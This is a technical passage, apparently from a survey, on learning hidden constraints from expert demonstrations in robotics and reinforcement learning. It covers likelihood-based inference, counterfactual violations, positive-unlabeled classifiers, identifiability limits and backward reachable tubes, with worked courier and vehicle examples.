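| Short and long routes | 0.050 | 100% | 1,139 |

The factor of 238 depends on the courier having made a separate choice on each of the five trips. If she chose once and then repeated that choice out of habit, the factor is 2.99.

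Ignorance weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose that one courier in five has never heard of the park path. If a single courier makes all five trips, they are only about 4.9 times as probable with a ban on the park as without one. However many trips she makes, the ratio can't go above 5, because she may not know about the path, in which case her trips look the same with or without a ban. If five different couriers make one trip each, and their knowledge is independent, the ratio is about 45. Trips by several demonstrators are therefore much better evidence than the same number of trips by one, unless the demonstrators all learned the area from the same incomplete map.

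Another weakness of the formula is that it counts similar options separately. Suppose the park has three nearly identical paths, each 2 kilometers long. The courier's decision is much the same as before, but the sum now includes the short route's weight three times. A ban on the park then makes the five trips about 16,000 times as probable, rather than 238 times.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, showed that people don't choose the way this calculation assumes. They asked online participants to pick a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. A second group saw two additional paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The standard formula predicted that only 23 percent of this group would go left, but 41 percent did. Bobu and colleagues proposed reducing each path's weight according to how many similar paths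 there are. Their version predicted 47.5 percent, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41 percent. The second group had only 37 people, and the experiment tested the choice of a path rather than the inference of a constraint. Still, a method that compares sums of weights will make the same error whenever the forbidden area contains many similar paths.

### Why likelihood alone forbids too much

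In the last row of the table, forbidding both routes makes the five trips 4.8 times as probable as forbidding only the short one. This is a more basic problem, because the courier has an obvious reason to avoid a 4-kilometer ride, and her choices are little evidence that anyone has banned it.

Forbidding something that the demonstrator never did can't lower the probability of what she did do, and it raises that probability if the forbidden behavior had a nonzero probability under the model. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the hypothesis space contains every possible set of state-action pairs, the probability of the demonstrations is always maximized by the trivial solution of forbidding every pair that doesn't appear in them.

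The long route matters less when the courier is more precise. If β is 10 instead of 1, the model predicts that almost nobody will take the long route by choice. Forbidding it then makes the five trips only about 1.0002 times as probable, whereas a single trip on the middle route makes a ban on the park about 22,000 times as probable as no ban. When the demonstrator is less precise, the learner expects to see more of the options occasionally, so it can wrongly forbid more of them.

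Kim and colleagues run into the same problem with a different kind of algorithm. One part searches for a policy that earns a high reward under the current constraint, and the other searches for a constraint that separates this policy from the expert's. Designers often keep the first part slightly random, so it visits every reachable state now and then. The second part therefore does best by forbidding every state that the expert never visited. Such a constraint fits the original task but is likely to fail when the robot gets a new task.

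Kim and colleagues address this by combining demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint, since experts with different goals visit different places. To be sure of identifying the constraint exactly, however, they need as many suitably different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must actually hold each expert back. A nine-cell floor with four moves from each cell would require 36 policies. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim instead for a policy that earns at least as much as the expert's and violates the true constraint hardly any more often.

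### Keeping the forbidden set small

One way to avoid the trivial solution is to restrict the hypothesis space. An engineer who knows the system can list plausible constraints and have the learner choose only from that list. For the courier, the list might include "no bicycles in parks" but leave out "no bicycles on that particular long road". As with the rows and columns of the nine-cell floor, the learner can't infer a constraint that isn't on the list.

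Even within a library, larger candidate regions have an advantage because they rule out more behavior. Stocking and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend candidate regions of roughly equal size.

Scobee and Sastry also consider penalizing large forbidden sets. This would discourage the learner from adding bans that explain very little, but the learner would have to compare every combination of states, actions and features. With 81 cells alone, there are 2^81 combinations, or about 2.4 septillion.

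The algorithm adds constraints one at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, action or feature of the environment. The algorithm picks the candidate that rules out the most expected behavior without conflicting with a demonstration, recomputes the expected behavior and repeats. *How To Not Drive* (2021) describes a version for driving. The program computes the best trip from the starting point of each expert demonstration under the current constraints. It then finds the state-action pair that occurs most often in these trips and never in the demonstrations, forbids that pair and repeats. The paper later replaces the counting with a trained model so that the method can handle continuous states.

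An algorithm like this is called greedy because it takes the largest gain available at each step and never revisits earlier choices. It may miss two constraints that would work better as a pair, but the two it chooses rule out at least 75 percent as much expected behavior as the best possible pair. The guaranteed minimum is 70 percent after three steps, and it never falls below 63 percent. This guarantee covers only how much behavior the constraints rule out and does not establish that they are real.

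Greedy selection doesn't prevent the trivial solution either. If it keeps going, it will eventually forbid everything that has some probability under the model but never appears in the demonstrations, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Scobee and Sastry base their rule on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from an observed one. The learner divides each route's observed share by its predicted share, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighting each by the route's observed share. The average is zero if the prediction is exactly right and grows as the prediction gets worse.

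The courier took the middle route on every observed trip. With nothing forbidden, the model predicts a 24.5 percent share for that route, so the KL divergence is ln(1/0.245), or 1.41. Banning the short route reduces it to 0.31, and also banning the long route reduces it to zero. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts the ban on the short route, which reduces the divergence by 1.09, and rejects the ban on the long route, which would reduce it by 0.31. With a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry use in their main examples, it accepts both.

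Because the rewards of the demonstrated trajectories cancel out, the reduction always equals the logarithm of Z/Z(C), where Z is the sum before the new constraint. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm therefore accepts a constraint if it rules out behavior to which the model currently assigns more than about 9.5 percent of the total probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the figure is 39 percent.

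Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas the probability of a set of demonstrations shrinks as the set grows. But the threshold also fails to get stricter when evidence is scarce. For example, the ban on the long route gains 0.31 whether the courier has made one trip or a thousand.

Stocking and colleagues' 2021 paper offers a check that does take the number into account. Suppose the learner gives a constraint a prior probability of c, and the model expects a proportion p of unconstrained demonstrators to violate it. If none of N demonstrators does, Bayes' rule gives the constraint a probability of

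c/(c + (1 − p)^N × (1 − c))

(The paper prints a minus sign where the plus should be.) The courier's five trips raise the probability of a ban on the short route from a prior of 10 percent to 96 percent. If that ban is in place, the same trips raise the probability of a ban on the long route from 10 to 35 percent. This seems much more sensible than concluding outright from five trips that both routes are forbidden, although the result depends on the prior. Stocking and colleagues apply the formula only to the most likely constraint, because the calculation quickly becomes impractical when many constraints may hold at once.

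### Results on grids and with people

Scobee and Sastry first tested their method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The agents started in the bottom-left corner and headed for the bottom-right corner, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions and preferring short paths. The constraints ruled out some cells, some moves, and one of two colored features attached to certain cells. The learner knew the layout and the preference for short paths, but not the constraints.

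With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm chose a feature, then an action and then several cells, all of them real constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the agents had almost no reason to make that move even when it was allowed. The model therefore predicted that the move would be rare with or without a ban, and its absence gave little evidence of one. A learner of this kind can't discover a ban on something the demonstrators had no reason to do. That does little harm while the robot has the same goal as the demonstrators, but it could matter a great deal if someone sends the robot to the top-left corner.

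The method chose more constraints that weren't real (false positives) when it had fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the observed behavior closely but got many of the constraints wrong.

Suppose the learner has already found all the real constraints, and banning a particular allowed cell would gain exactly 0.1. The chance that N independent demonstrators all miss this cell is exp(−0.1N), which is 37 percent for ten demonstrators and 0.7 percent for fifty. If banning the cell would gain only 0.01, the chances are 90 and 61 percent. Many cells of this second kind pass a low threshold, and it takes hundreds of demonstrations to show that they are allowed.

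The formula for the probability of a trajectory is exact only if the outcome of each action is certain. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to agents that sometimes slip. Such an agent can't guarantee that it will avoid a forbidden cell, so the constraint limits the chance of entering it on any one move. The learner also estimates that limit, choosing the lowest value consistent with the risks the demonstrators took.

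In their simulation, agents slipped in a random direction on one move in ten. The first five constraints the method chose from 100 demonstrations were real, although the benefit of adding more fell after the fourth. The sixth, on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, was wrong, and the method missed real constraints farther out.

In Scobee and Sastry's other test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room to a fixed point with an obstacle in the way. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square and used a reward learned from earlier walks through the empty space, which was essentially a preference for short distances. The method correctly inferred from the volunteers' paths that there was an obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the cells that the obstacle covered, but those were enough to make visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three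 empty cells.

A lower threshold might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of adding more cells like those three. A higher one might have removed them, but Scobee found that the inferred constraints, including the three false ones, predicted the volunteers' paths better than the real obstacle did. The false constraints shifted the expected paths toward the left side of the obstacle. Scobee concluded that the algorithm was working as intended and that something missing from the model may have influenced how people walked. If the volunteers preferred to pass on the left, the method could represent that preference only as a place where they couldn't go.

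## Substitutes for the missing violations

Training a program to tell allowed behavior from forbidden behavior normally involves labeled examples of both. Demonstrations supply only allowed behavior, and a classifier trained on them alone can score perfectly by allowing everything. Since 2018, several groups of engineers have tried to generate the missing examples from counterfactual trajectories, which are courses of action that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't. They treat such a trajectory as a probable violation if it would have earned more reward than the demonstration.

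A manufactured violation is vaguer than a real one that somebody has objected to, because it shows only that some step in a trajectory is forbidden, not which one. The methods differ mainly in how they find the trajectories the demonstrator declined and how they decide which steps broke the constraint.

### Sampling cheaper paths

Chou and colleagues assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's objective function, how the system moves and the limits of its controls. For each demonstration, their program looks for trajectories that have the same start and goal, respect every known limit and score better on that objective. If the demonstration was the best permitted trajectory, each better-scoring one must enter the forbidden set somewhere.

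There are usually infinitely many lower-cost trajectories, so the program samples them with a procedure called hit-and-run, which treats each trajectory as a point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from a point in the set of lower-cost trajectories, it picks a random direction, moves a random distance that keeps it inside the set, and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover the set evenly.

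The program then divides the environment into cells and gives each cell a value of 0 if it is allowed or 1 if it is forbidden. The values must meet two requirements:

- the cells on each demonstration add up to 0;
- the cells on each cheaper trajectory add up to at least 1.

A solver searches for values that satisfy both. To find out whether a cell must be forbidden, the program sets its value to 0, meaning allowed, and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, every forbidden set that fits the evidence contains that cell.

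How much this adds depends on which moves the demonstrator can make. On the nine-cell floor, someone who can move only up, down, left or right needs at least four moves to get from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. The walk up the side and along the top takes four, so no path is shorter and all 16 possible sets of forbidden cells remain. If diagonal moves are also possible, a walker avoiding the center might go up one cell, diagonally to the middle of the top row and then right, a distance of about 3.4 cells. The only shorter path is the straight diagonal through the center, at about 2.8. The walker's own path includes both ends of that diagonal, so the center must be forbidden, which cuts the number of possible sets from 32 to 16.

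A lower-cost path is much weaker evidence when it crosses many unvisited cells. If it crosses ten, it rules out only the case in which all ten are allowed, about one combination in a thousand. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and sample alternatives to short segments of it. This is valid when the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its segments, because lowering the cost of one segment then lowers the total.

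Their five-by-five grid was small enough to list every better-scoring path instead of sampling. The table shows how many forbidden sets remained possible.

| Demonstrations | Using the safe paths only | Using the cheaper paths as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in which of two cells they include. No task on this grid has a better path that crosses just one of them, so the learner can tell that at least one is forbidden, but not which one or whether both are.

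A single demonstration can be enough to infer a constraint if the learner is given the relevant feature in advance. In another test, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground where it would slip on slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner was given steepness as the only relevant feature, and it recovered the limit exactly from one path.

Chou and colleagues name the division into cells as their method's largest shortcoming. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A simulated robot with an 18-dimensional state would need 10^18 cells even with only ten divisions per dimension.

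### Training a policy to find the shortcuts

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the grid with a neural network that scores each state-action pair from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). The paper illustrates the problem with two bridges, the lower of which is quicker but has a lion on it. The simulator leaves out the lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert takes the upper one because they know about the lion.

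Training alternates between two steps:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can while almost never doing anything to which the network gives a low score.
2. The program adjusts the network to raise its scores on the expert's trajectories and lower them on the policy's.

In the first round, the network has not yet learned to score the lower bridge differently, and the policy crosses it. The second step reduces that bridge's score, so the next policy has to cross another way. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the two adjustments cancel out and the network stops changing. The procedure approximates Scobee and Sastry's likelihood calculation, using the policy's trajectories instead of a sum over every possible trajectory. An additional term in the training objective favors scores near 1, which discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

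In one test, Anwar and colleagues used a track with golden tiles that gave a reward each time an agent drove onto one. The designer meant the agent to drive laps, but an unconstrained agent got more reward by stepping back and forth on a single tile. They also tested two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both move backward more easily than forward, so the hidden constraint ruled out positions more than three units behind the origin. In all three tests, the policies trained with the learned constraint did as well as the expert.

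A variant of an older imitation method did the same. The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues applied constraints learned from Ant to a different robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Only their own constraint let the new robots match an expert. The constraints from the imitation method and from an ordinary classifier prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots with no constraint.

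Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, dispute part of this comparison. They re-ran the original code for HalfCheetah and compared the learned forbidden regions directly with the real one. The ordinary classifier's region was as accurate as the other method's. Its policy had earned less reward because the classifier gives a score of about 0.5 to states that both the expert and the policy visit, and the training procedure counted each such visit as half a violation. Because the procedure tolerated no violations, the penalty kept growing. When Peng and Billard counted only scores below 0.2 as forbidden, the classifier's policy earned as much reward as the other method's. This shows that a robot's reward and violation count are an unreliable guide to whether the learned constraint is right. The re-run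 didn't cover the transfer tests, where the same fault may also have played a part.

### Several tasks under one constraint

Kim and colleagues use several tasks to keep the constraint network from forbidding every place that one expert never went. Each task has its own reward and policy, but all the tasks share one learned constraint, chosen from those that every expert satisfies.

If one expert never uses a corridor but another walks down it, the program has to allow that corridor. Extra tasks can also reveal real limits, because a policy with a new goal may try a shortcut that would have been useless in the other tasks.

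Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated ant robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. In each of ten tasks, the robot had to cross from the left side to a cell in the right-hand column. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, while one trained on all ten approximately recovered the real maze.

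They also trained ten separate networks and combined the results, either by averaging them or by taking the highest value for each cell. Neither method worked. If only one expert uses a corridor, nine of the networks are trained without evidence that it is allowed. Their values outweigh the tenth network's in the average, and taking the highest value forbids a cell whenever any one network does.

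Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough training tasks, the learned policies do nearly as well as the experts on new tasks, in both reward and safety. In their bound, doubling the number of candidate constraints adds a fixed number of required tasks, while halving the permitted error quadruples the number required. The guarantee applies to the average over new tasks drawn from the same source as the training tasks, so it would not cover cleaning windows for a kitchen robot trained on demonstrations of making toast and washing dishes.

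### Treating the policy's behavior as unlabeled

A policy that takes a forbidden shortcut still spends much of its trip in allowed states. An ordinary classifier is trained with all of the policy's states labeled forbidden, including the allowed ones. Positive-unlabeled learning is designed for data in which some examples are labeled positive and the rest are an unlabeled mixture of positives and negatives. Peng and Billard apply it by treating the demonstrated states as positive, meaning allowed, and the policy's states as the unlabeled mixture.

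Their first version trains a classifier to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states and then corrects its output. It assumes that, among the recorded visits to any allowed state, the same fraction f comes from demonstrations. This gives

P(demonstrated | state) = f × P(allowed | state)

If f is 0.4, then 40 of every 100 visits to any allowed state come from the expert and 60 from the policy. The classifier scores all these states 0.4, so the usual cutoff of 0.5 would forbid them all. Forbidden states score 0 because the expert never visits them. A cutoff of half of f, or 0.2, separates the two groups correctly. Peng and Billard set the cutoff by hand in their experiments, at 0.2 or 0.3.

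The assumption is strong. The street leading to the park gate is open to bicycles, but a courier who never enters the park may have no reason to ride down it. A policy heading for the park uses it on every trip. All the recorded visits to the street then come from the policy, so the street gets a score near 0, and no cutoff can distinguish it from the park.

*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) describes a second version that drops this assumption. This version keeps only the policy's trajectories that earn more reward than a demonstration from the same starting point. It treats states on them that are more than a chosen distance from the nearest demonstrated states as examples of forbidden behavior, and leaves most of the closer ones out of the training data. It then trains an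 ordinary classifier on these examples and the demonstrations.

The program also stores the forbidden examples from earlier rounds. Without them, once a policy stops using a shortcut, the new data no longer contain it, and later adjustments may make the network allow it again. This doesn't happen on a grid, because the algorithm leaves a forbidden cell forbidden.

Distance is a crude guide, however, because the street to the park gate may be as far from the courier's usual route as the park is. The result also depends heavily on the chosen distance. If it is zero, the method forbids almost every state that the policy visits and the expert doesn't. For HalfCheetah, Peng and Billard chose the distance by assuming that about 80 percent of the states an unconstrained policy visits were forbidden, which requires considerable prior knowledge of the constraint being inferred.

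In a test with a robot arm that had to avoid tall cylinders, the method found 94.2 percent of the forbidden region, but only 47.6 percent of what it marked was really forbidden. The learned region was therefore about twice the size of the real one. A policy trained with it broke the real constraint on only 0.47 percent of its steps, but that rate doesn't measure how much harmless space the robot lost. The method did better at learning a speed limit for the arm, with an overlap of 0.87 compared with 0.46 for the cylinders. Overlap here is the region that both the learned and the real constraint forbid, divided by the region that either forbids.

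### Varying a demonstration inside a learned model

All the methods that train a policy need somewhere for it to practice. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a method called Counterfactual KKT, which makes its violations inside a model learned from the demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. The program trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, using the demonstrations as data.
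2. It takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 variants by adding random noise to the actions. The model predicts where each variant would lead.
3. It adds up the reward along each variant, plus an estimate of what the demonstrator could still earn from the final state. It scores the original actions in the same way.
4. It keeps the variants that score higher than the original and trains a constraint network to give them values that mean "forbidden".

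This relies on the result that any course of action earning more than the best permitted one must break the constraint at some step. In the lemma that applies it to a stretch of H steps, with states x and actions u, the ideal score is

J = r(x_0, u_0) + γ r(x_1, u_1) + … + γ^(H−1) r(x_(H−1), u_(H−1)) + γ^H V*(x_H)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V* is the most that anyone could earn from the final state in the remaining time without breaking the constraint. If the demonstration is optimal, a variant with a higher J than the demonstrated actions breaks the constraint in at least one of its H steps. When there is no permitted way to continue from a variant's final state, V* is minus infinity, so that variant can't have the higher score.

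The program can only approximate this because it uses a learned model of the dynamics and an estimate of V*. It also pushes up the average constraint value over all 24 steps, although the lemma guarantees only one violation. Zhang and colleagues checked the approximation on five simulated robots whose real constraints they knew. Between 92 and 100 percent of the variants that the program kept contained a violation.

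The selection made much less difference for some robots than for others. For a walking robot with a speed limit, 97 percent of the states in the kept variants were forbidden, compared with about 74 percent in a general collection of mediocre behavior. For an ant robot with a speed limit, the figures were 85 and 23 percent. The length of the variants also matters. For HalfCheetah, which must not go too far back, none of the variants broke the constraint at the first step, but 83 percent were in violation by the last.

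A network trained on these variants alone classified everything in the test data as forbidden for all five robots. It had learned to rank states fairly well, but not which threshold separates allowed states from forbidden ones. The other half of the method counters this with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. At such a solution, any small change that would increase the reward would also violate a constraint. If a driver could save time by moving slightly to the left and doesn't, the conditions imply a boundary on the left. The method penalizes the network when its constraint doesn't fit the demonstrations in this way, or when it classifies a demonstrated step as forbidden.

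Used alone, the KKT training allowed too much for four of the five robots. Zhang and colleagues compared the share of test data each network allowed with the share that was really allowed. The average gap was 53 percentage points with the variants alone, 23 with the KKT training alone and 12 with both.

They then compared the full method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also receives recordings of behavior that may include violations. In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and real forbidden regions was 0.707 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. They marked the highest-scoring 15 percent of each map as forbidden, so the overlap measures whether a method ranks places correctly, not whether it could find the boundary on its own.

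When a planner used the learned maps, the robot spent 4.2 to 9.3 percent of its time in forbidden areas, depending on the maze. With the maps from ICSDICE, it spent 14.0 to 20.9 percent. Even with the real map, the robot cut corners and spent up to 6 percent of its time in forbidden areas, so some violations came from the steering.

The next table gives the results for the five robots, as the average number of steps in violation during an episode of 1,000 steps.

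| Robot and hidden constraint | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |

These are averages over ten runs that varied widely. For HalfCheetah, the standard deviations were 58.9 and 48.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Although the constraint network was trained without any violations, the robots' final policies were trained partly on recordings that contained some. Zhang and colleagues kept this arrangement to make the comparison with the older methods fair.

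### Lowering the value of unfamiliar states

SafeQIL, a method by Papadopoulos and Vouros, changes the agent's Q-values without labeling anything as forbidden or producing a constraint. A Q-value is an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking an action in a given state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a forbidden shortcut gets a high Q-value because it brings a high reward.

SafeQIL trains a network to estimate how likely a state is to belong among the demonstrated ones. When a state seems not to belong, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task's reward. Training also lowers the Q-value whenever it exceeds that of a similar demonstrated state. In the courier example, this would stop a ride through the park from looking better than a comparable stretch of her usual route, without banning the park. The agent can still learn to pass through unfamiliar states if they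 lead back to familiar ones.

For each of four simulated navigation and pushing tasks, Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations by people using a keyboard, who incurred no safety costs. SafeQIL's costs were 30 to 92 percent lower than those of an agent that ignored safety, but never close to zero. In the easiest task to compare, driving to a goal among hazards, SafeQIL had a cost of 34 and a reward of 5, while the agent that ignored safety had a cost of 49 and a reward of 27. The people's average reward was 11. In two of the other tasks, SafeQIL's average reward was slightly negative.

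The evidence for the limit on Q-values is also mixed. Without the limit, the average cost in the goal task was somewhat lower, at 29 instead of 34, but varied about five times as much between runs. There were only three runs of each version.

SafeQIL doesn't produce a separate constraint, so an engineer has nothing to inspect or transfer to a robot with a different goal. Its caution also applies to unfamiliar states in general, even safe ones.

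### When the assumptions fail

These methods forbid too much when the demonstrator is careless. Chou and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing a margin for error, but a large margin leaves few paths to learn from. When people steered a simulated car, they treated a path as certainly forbidden if its cost was below 90 percent of the demonstration's, and lowered that probability steadily to zero as the cost approached the demonstration's. This experiment still had the highest error of any they ran.

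Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simpler test, where the learner knew the constraint was a wall and had to find its position from one demonstration. For HalfCheetah, it put the wall at −2.98; the real position was −3. For an ant robot with the same wall, it put the wall at −2.05, which forbids 0.95 units of permitted ground. The ant's demonstration fitted the KKT conditions less well than HalfCheetah's.

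Kim and colleagues assume less about the demonstrator. For a single task, their guarantee requires the expert to be safe, but the expert doesn't have to be optimal. When they added random noise to the experts' actions, the method didn't recover the exact constraint, but it learned a policy that was as safe as the expert's and earned more reward.

All four ways of manufacturing violations also depend on knowing what the demonstrator wanted. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the true reward with a learned approximation. For the ant robot with limits on its joint speeds, violations rose from 15 to 89 per episode. They fell to 67 when the approximation was also trained to match the true reward's gradients, but those gradients wouldn't be available if the reward were unknown.

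A learner can do without the reward by treating everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe and only mixing trajectories it has seen. Kim and colleagues attribute this method to David Lindner and colleagues, and object that such a learner may perform very badly on any new task.

Errors in the dynamics model can make impossible shortcuts look possible. A model trained only on demonstrations is likely to be least accurate away from them, which is where the variants go. If it wrongly predicts that a robot can reach a place quickly, the program may mark that place as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on accurate dynamics among their method's limitations. Even when the dynamics are known, the program can mark the wrong place. Chou and colleagues represent a continuous path by a series of points, and the path can cross a forbidden cell between two of them. The program may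 then mark a permitted cell elsewhere on the path as forbidden. If a later demonstration passes through that cell, the program discards the path that led to the mistake.

The remaining difficulty is exploration, because a policy that searches for forbidden shortcuts is informative only when it takes them. That does no harm in a simulator, but a robot learning this way in a real kitchen would have to break plates. Chou et al. and Zhang et al. avoid the problem by calculating the alternatives instead of trying them. The other methods need a simulator or a place where violations are tolerable, and Anwar et al. give industrial plants as an example where even a basic simulator is hard to build.

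## What a learned constraint represents

Even a learner with flawless counterfactual trajectories may not recover the rule that the demonstrator had in mind. Consider again the driver who crosses a forest without touching a tree. A state includes the car's speed and heading as well as its position, and the driver's recordings leave out at least three kinds of state:

- the forbidden set itself, in which the car is touching a tree;
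- states in which a crash has become unavoidable, such as driving straight at a trunk five meters away at 100 km/h;
- states that nobody had a reason to visit, such as a clearing that leads nowhere.

The driver's rule forbids only the collisions. A learner that forbids all three would still reproduce the driver's trips, as long as it has the same car and destinations.

### What demonstrations can prove

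Chou and colleagues proved that a learner can be certain a state is forbidden only if that state lies near the edge of the forbidden set. If no single step is longer than Δx, the state must be within Δx of the edge.

In a simple example, fog hides a pond from the learner, but the people walking around it know where the water is and stay dry. None of their steps is longer than a meter. The learner sees their footprints and knows that any shorter route would have put at least one foot in the water. To be certain that a particular spot is water, it needs a shorter route on which every other footprint is known to be dry. The footprints just before and after the spot are then on dry ground, so the spot is no more than a meter from the bank. A route through the middle of the pond has several wet footprints in a row, and the learner can tell only that at least one of them is wet. More routes through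 the middle don't help, because each gives only the same kind of information.

The strip that can be proved to be water gets narrower as the steps get shorter, and it shrinks to the line of the bank when the path is continuous, such as the track of a wheel.

Often the learner can't prove even the whole strip. One example is a five-by-five floor with a forbidden three-by-three block in the middle, where people can move diagonally and take the shortest permitted path. The learner can't prove that the center of the block is forbidden, because all its neighbors are forbidden too. The middle cell on each side of the block touches permitted cells, but stepping into it and back out is never shorter than walking past. A diagonal path through a corner of the block is shorter than the way around it, as it was through the center of the nine-cell floor, so a person who goes around reveals that the corner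 is forbidden. Even from perfect demonstrations, the learner can therefore prove only the four corners forbidden, out of nine forbidden cells. Chou and colleagues saw the same effect in their simulations, where the method couldn't establish the parts of an obstacle along its long straight edges.

A vehicle whose controls allow only one way to get from one recorded point to the next, such as a train on a track, provides no alternatives to learn from.

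A learner can fill in the rest by guessing. When Chou and colleagues added a preference for neighboring cells to have the same status, their program recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error, but such guesses aren't guaranteed to be right. A drone that can land in the middle of the pond needs the interior to be marked. A robot whose steps are no longer than the demonstrators' may not need this, provided the learner has marked the whole rim, because it can't reach the middle without crossing the rim.

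### When a crash is already unavoidable

The learned constraint can also be larger than the forbidden set. Suppose a truck is driving at 10 meters per second down a lane too narrow for swerving, and a fallen tree lies across it. If the truck can slow by at most 2.5 meters per second every second, it needs 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 meters to stop. At 15 meters from the tree, the truck hasn't hit anything, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

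Control engineers call all such states, together with the crashes, the backward reachable tube of the forbidden set. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines it as the states from which the system will enter the forbidden set within a given time, regardless of the control inputs, under some worst-case disturbance such as a gust of wind.

Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who avoids the forbidden set and one who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies, whatever goal they share. An expert who stays out of the tube also stays out of the forbidden set, because the tube contains it. And an expert who never crashes never enters the tube, because anyone who did would go on to crash. No number of recordings of the truck can therefore show whether its driver objects only to hitting trees or also to being 15 meters from one at that speed.

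The same argument works for any set that contains the tree and stays within the tube. Behavior is therefore consistent with a range of constraints, and the learning algorithm determines which one results.

The second step assumes that a driver who enters the tube will certainly crash. Under the worst-case definition, however, a driver could enter the tube, encounter no gust and drive on, so the recording would contain a state from the tube. The lemma holds exactly only if the actual disturbance is as bad as the definition allows, or if there is no disturbance.

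Qadri and colleagues then ask which constraint a standard algorithm finds. Their theorem concerns a single round of an idealized version, in which a classifier compares the states that the expert visits with those that an unconstrained policy visits. It assumes that:

- the expert acts slightly at random, and so has some chance of visiting every state outside the tube;
- the unconstrained policy is random in the same way, and has some chance of visiting every state;
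- the classifier can represent any function and is trained to perfection.

The best score for a state s is then

c(s) = log(ρ_policy(s)/ρ_expert(s))

where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the score is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite. Even a state that the policy visits 10,000 times as often as the expert scores only 9.2 and counts as allowed. The states with infinite scores are therefore exactly the tube.

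This seems to contradict the pond example, where the learner could prove very little. The results differ because of the first assumption, that the expert eventually goes everywhere that is safe. If that holds, any place nobody visited must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues don't assume it, so for them the lack of visits proves nothing. No real set of recordings covers every safe place, and a clearing that leads nowhere has a frequency of zero, just as the tube does. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and point out that pooling demonstrations from experts with different tasks comes closer to it.

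They tested the result on a simulated car with a position and a heading, which had to get past a round obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and a sluggish version by up to 0.7. Disturbances could push either car by up to 0.6 units along each axis. For each version, they trained experts who knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, and ran five rounds of a multi-task algorithm. They separately computed the true tube on a grid of eight million states.

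The learned regions looked much like the true tubes, and the sluggish car's region was clearly larger. This comparison is mostly visual. Qadri and colleagues report accuracy scores averaged over three runs, but they describe these scores as comparing the learned region with the obstacle rather than with the tube. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the experts rarely visited.

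The experiment also suggests why this went unnoticed. A vehicle that can stop or turn instantly has a tube no larger than the obstacle, and much of the earlier research used such agents. The agents on Scobee and Sastry's grid, for example, had no momentum.

### Moving a constraint to another vehicle

A bicycle in the lane, also moving at 10 meters per second, can stop in 10 meters if it slows down by 5 meters per second every second. A constraint learned from the truck would still keep the bicycle at least 20 meters from the tree at that speed, although it could safely come as close as 10 meters. In a tighter space, the bicycle might have no permitted way to do its job.

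A constraint learned from the bicycle doesn't make the truck too cautious if the bicycle can do everything the truck can. The constraint forbids states from which the bicycle can't stop before the tree, and the truck couldn't stop from those states either. Qadri and colleagues write that a constraint learned from a moderately agile vehicle makes a less agile one too cautious as well, but this doesn't follow in their setup, where the more agile vehicle can do everything the other can.

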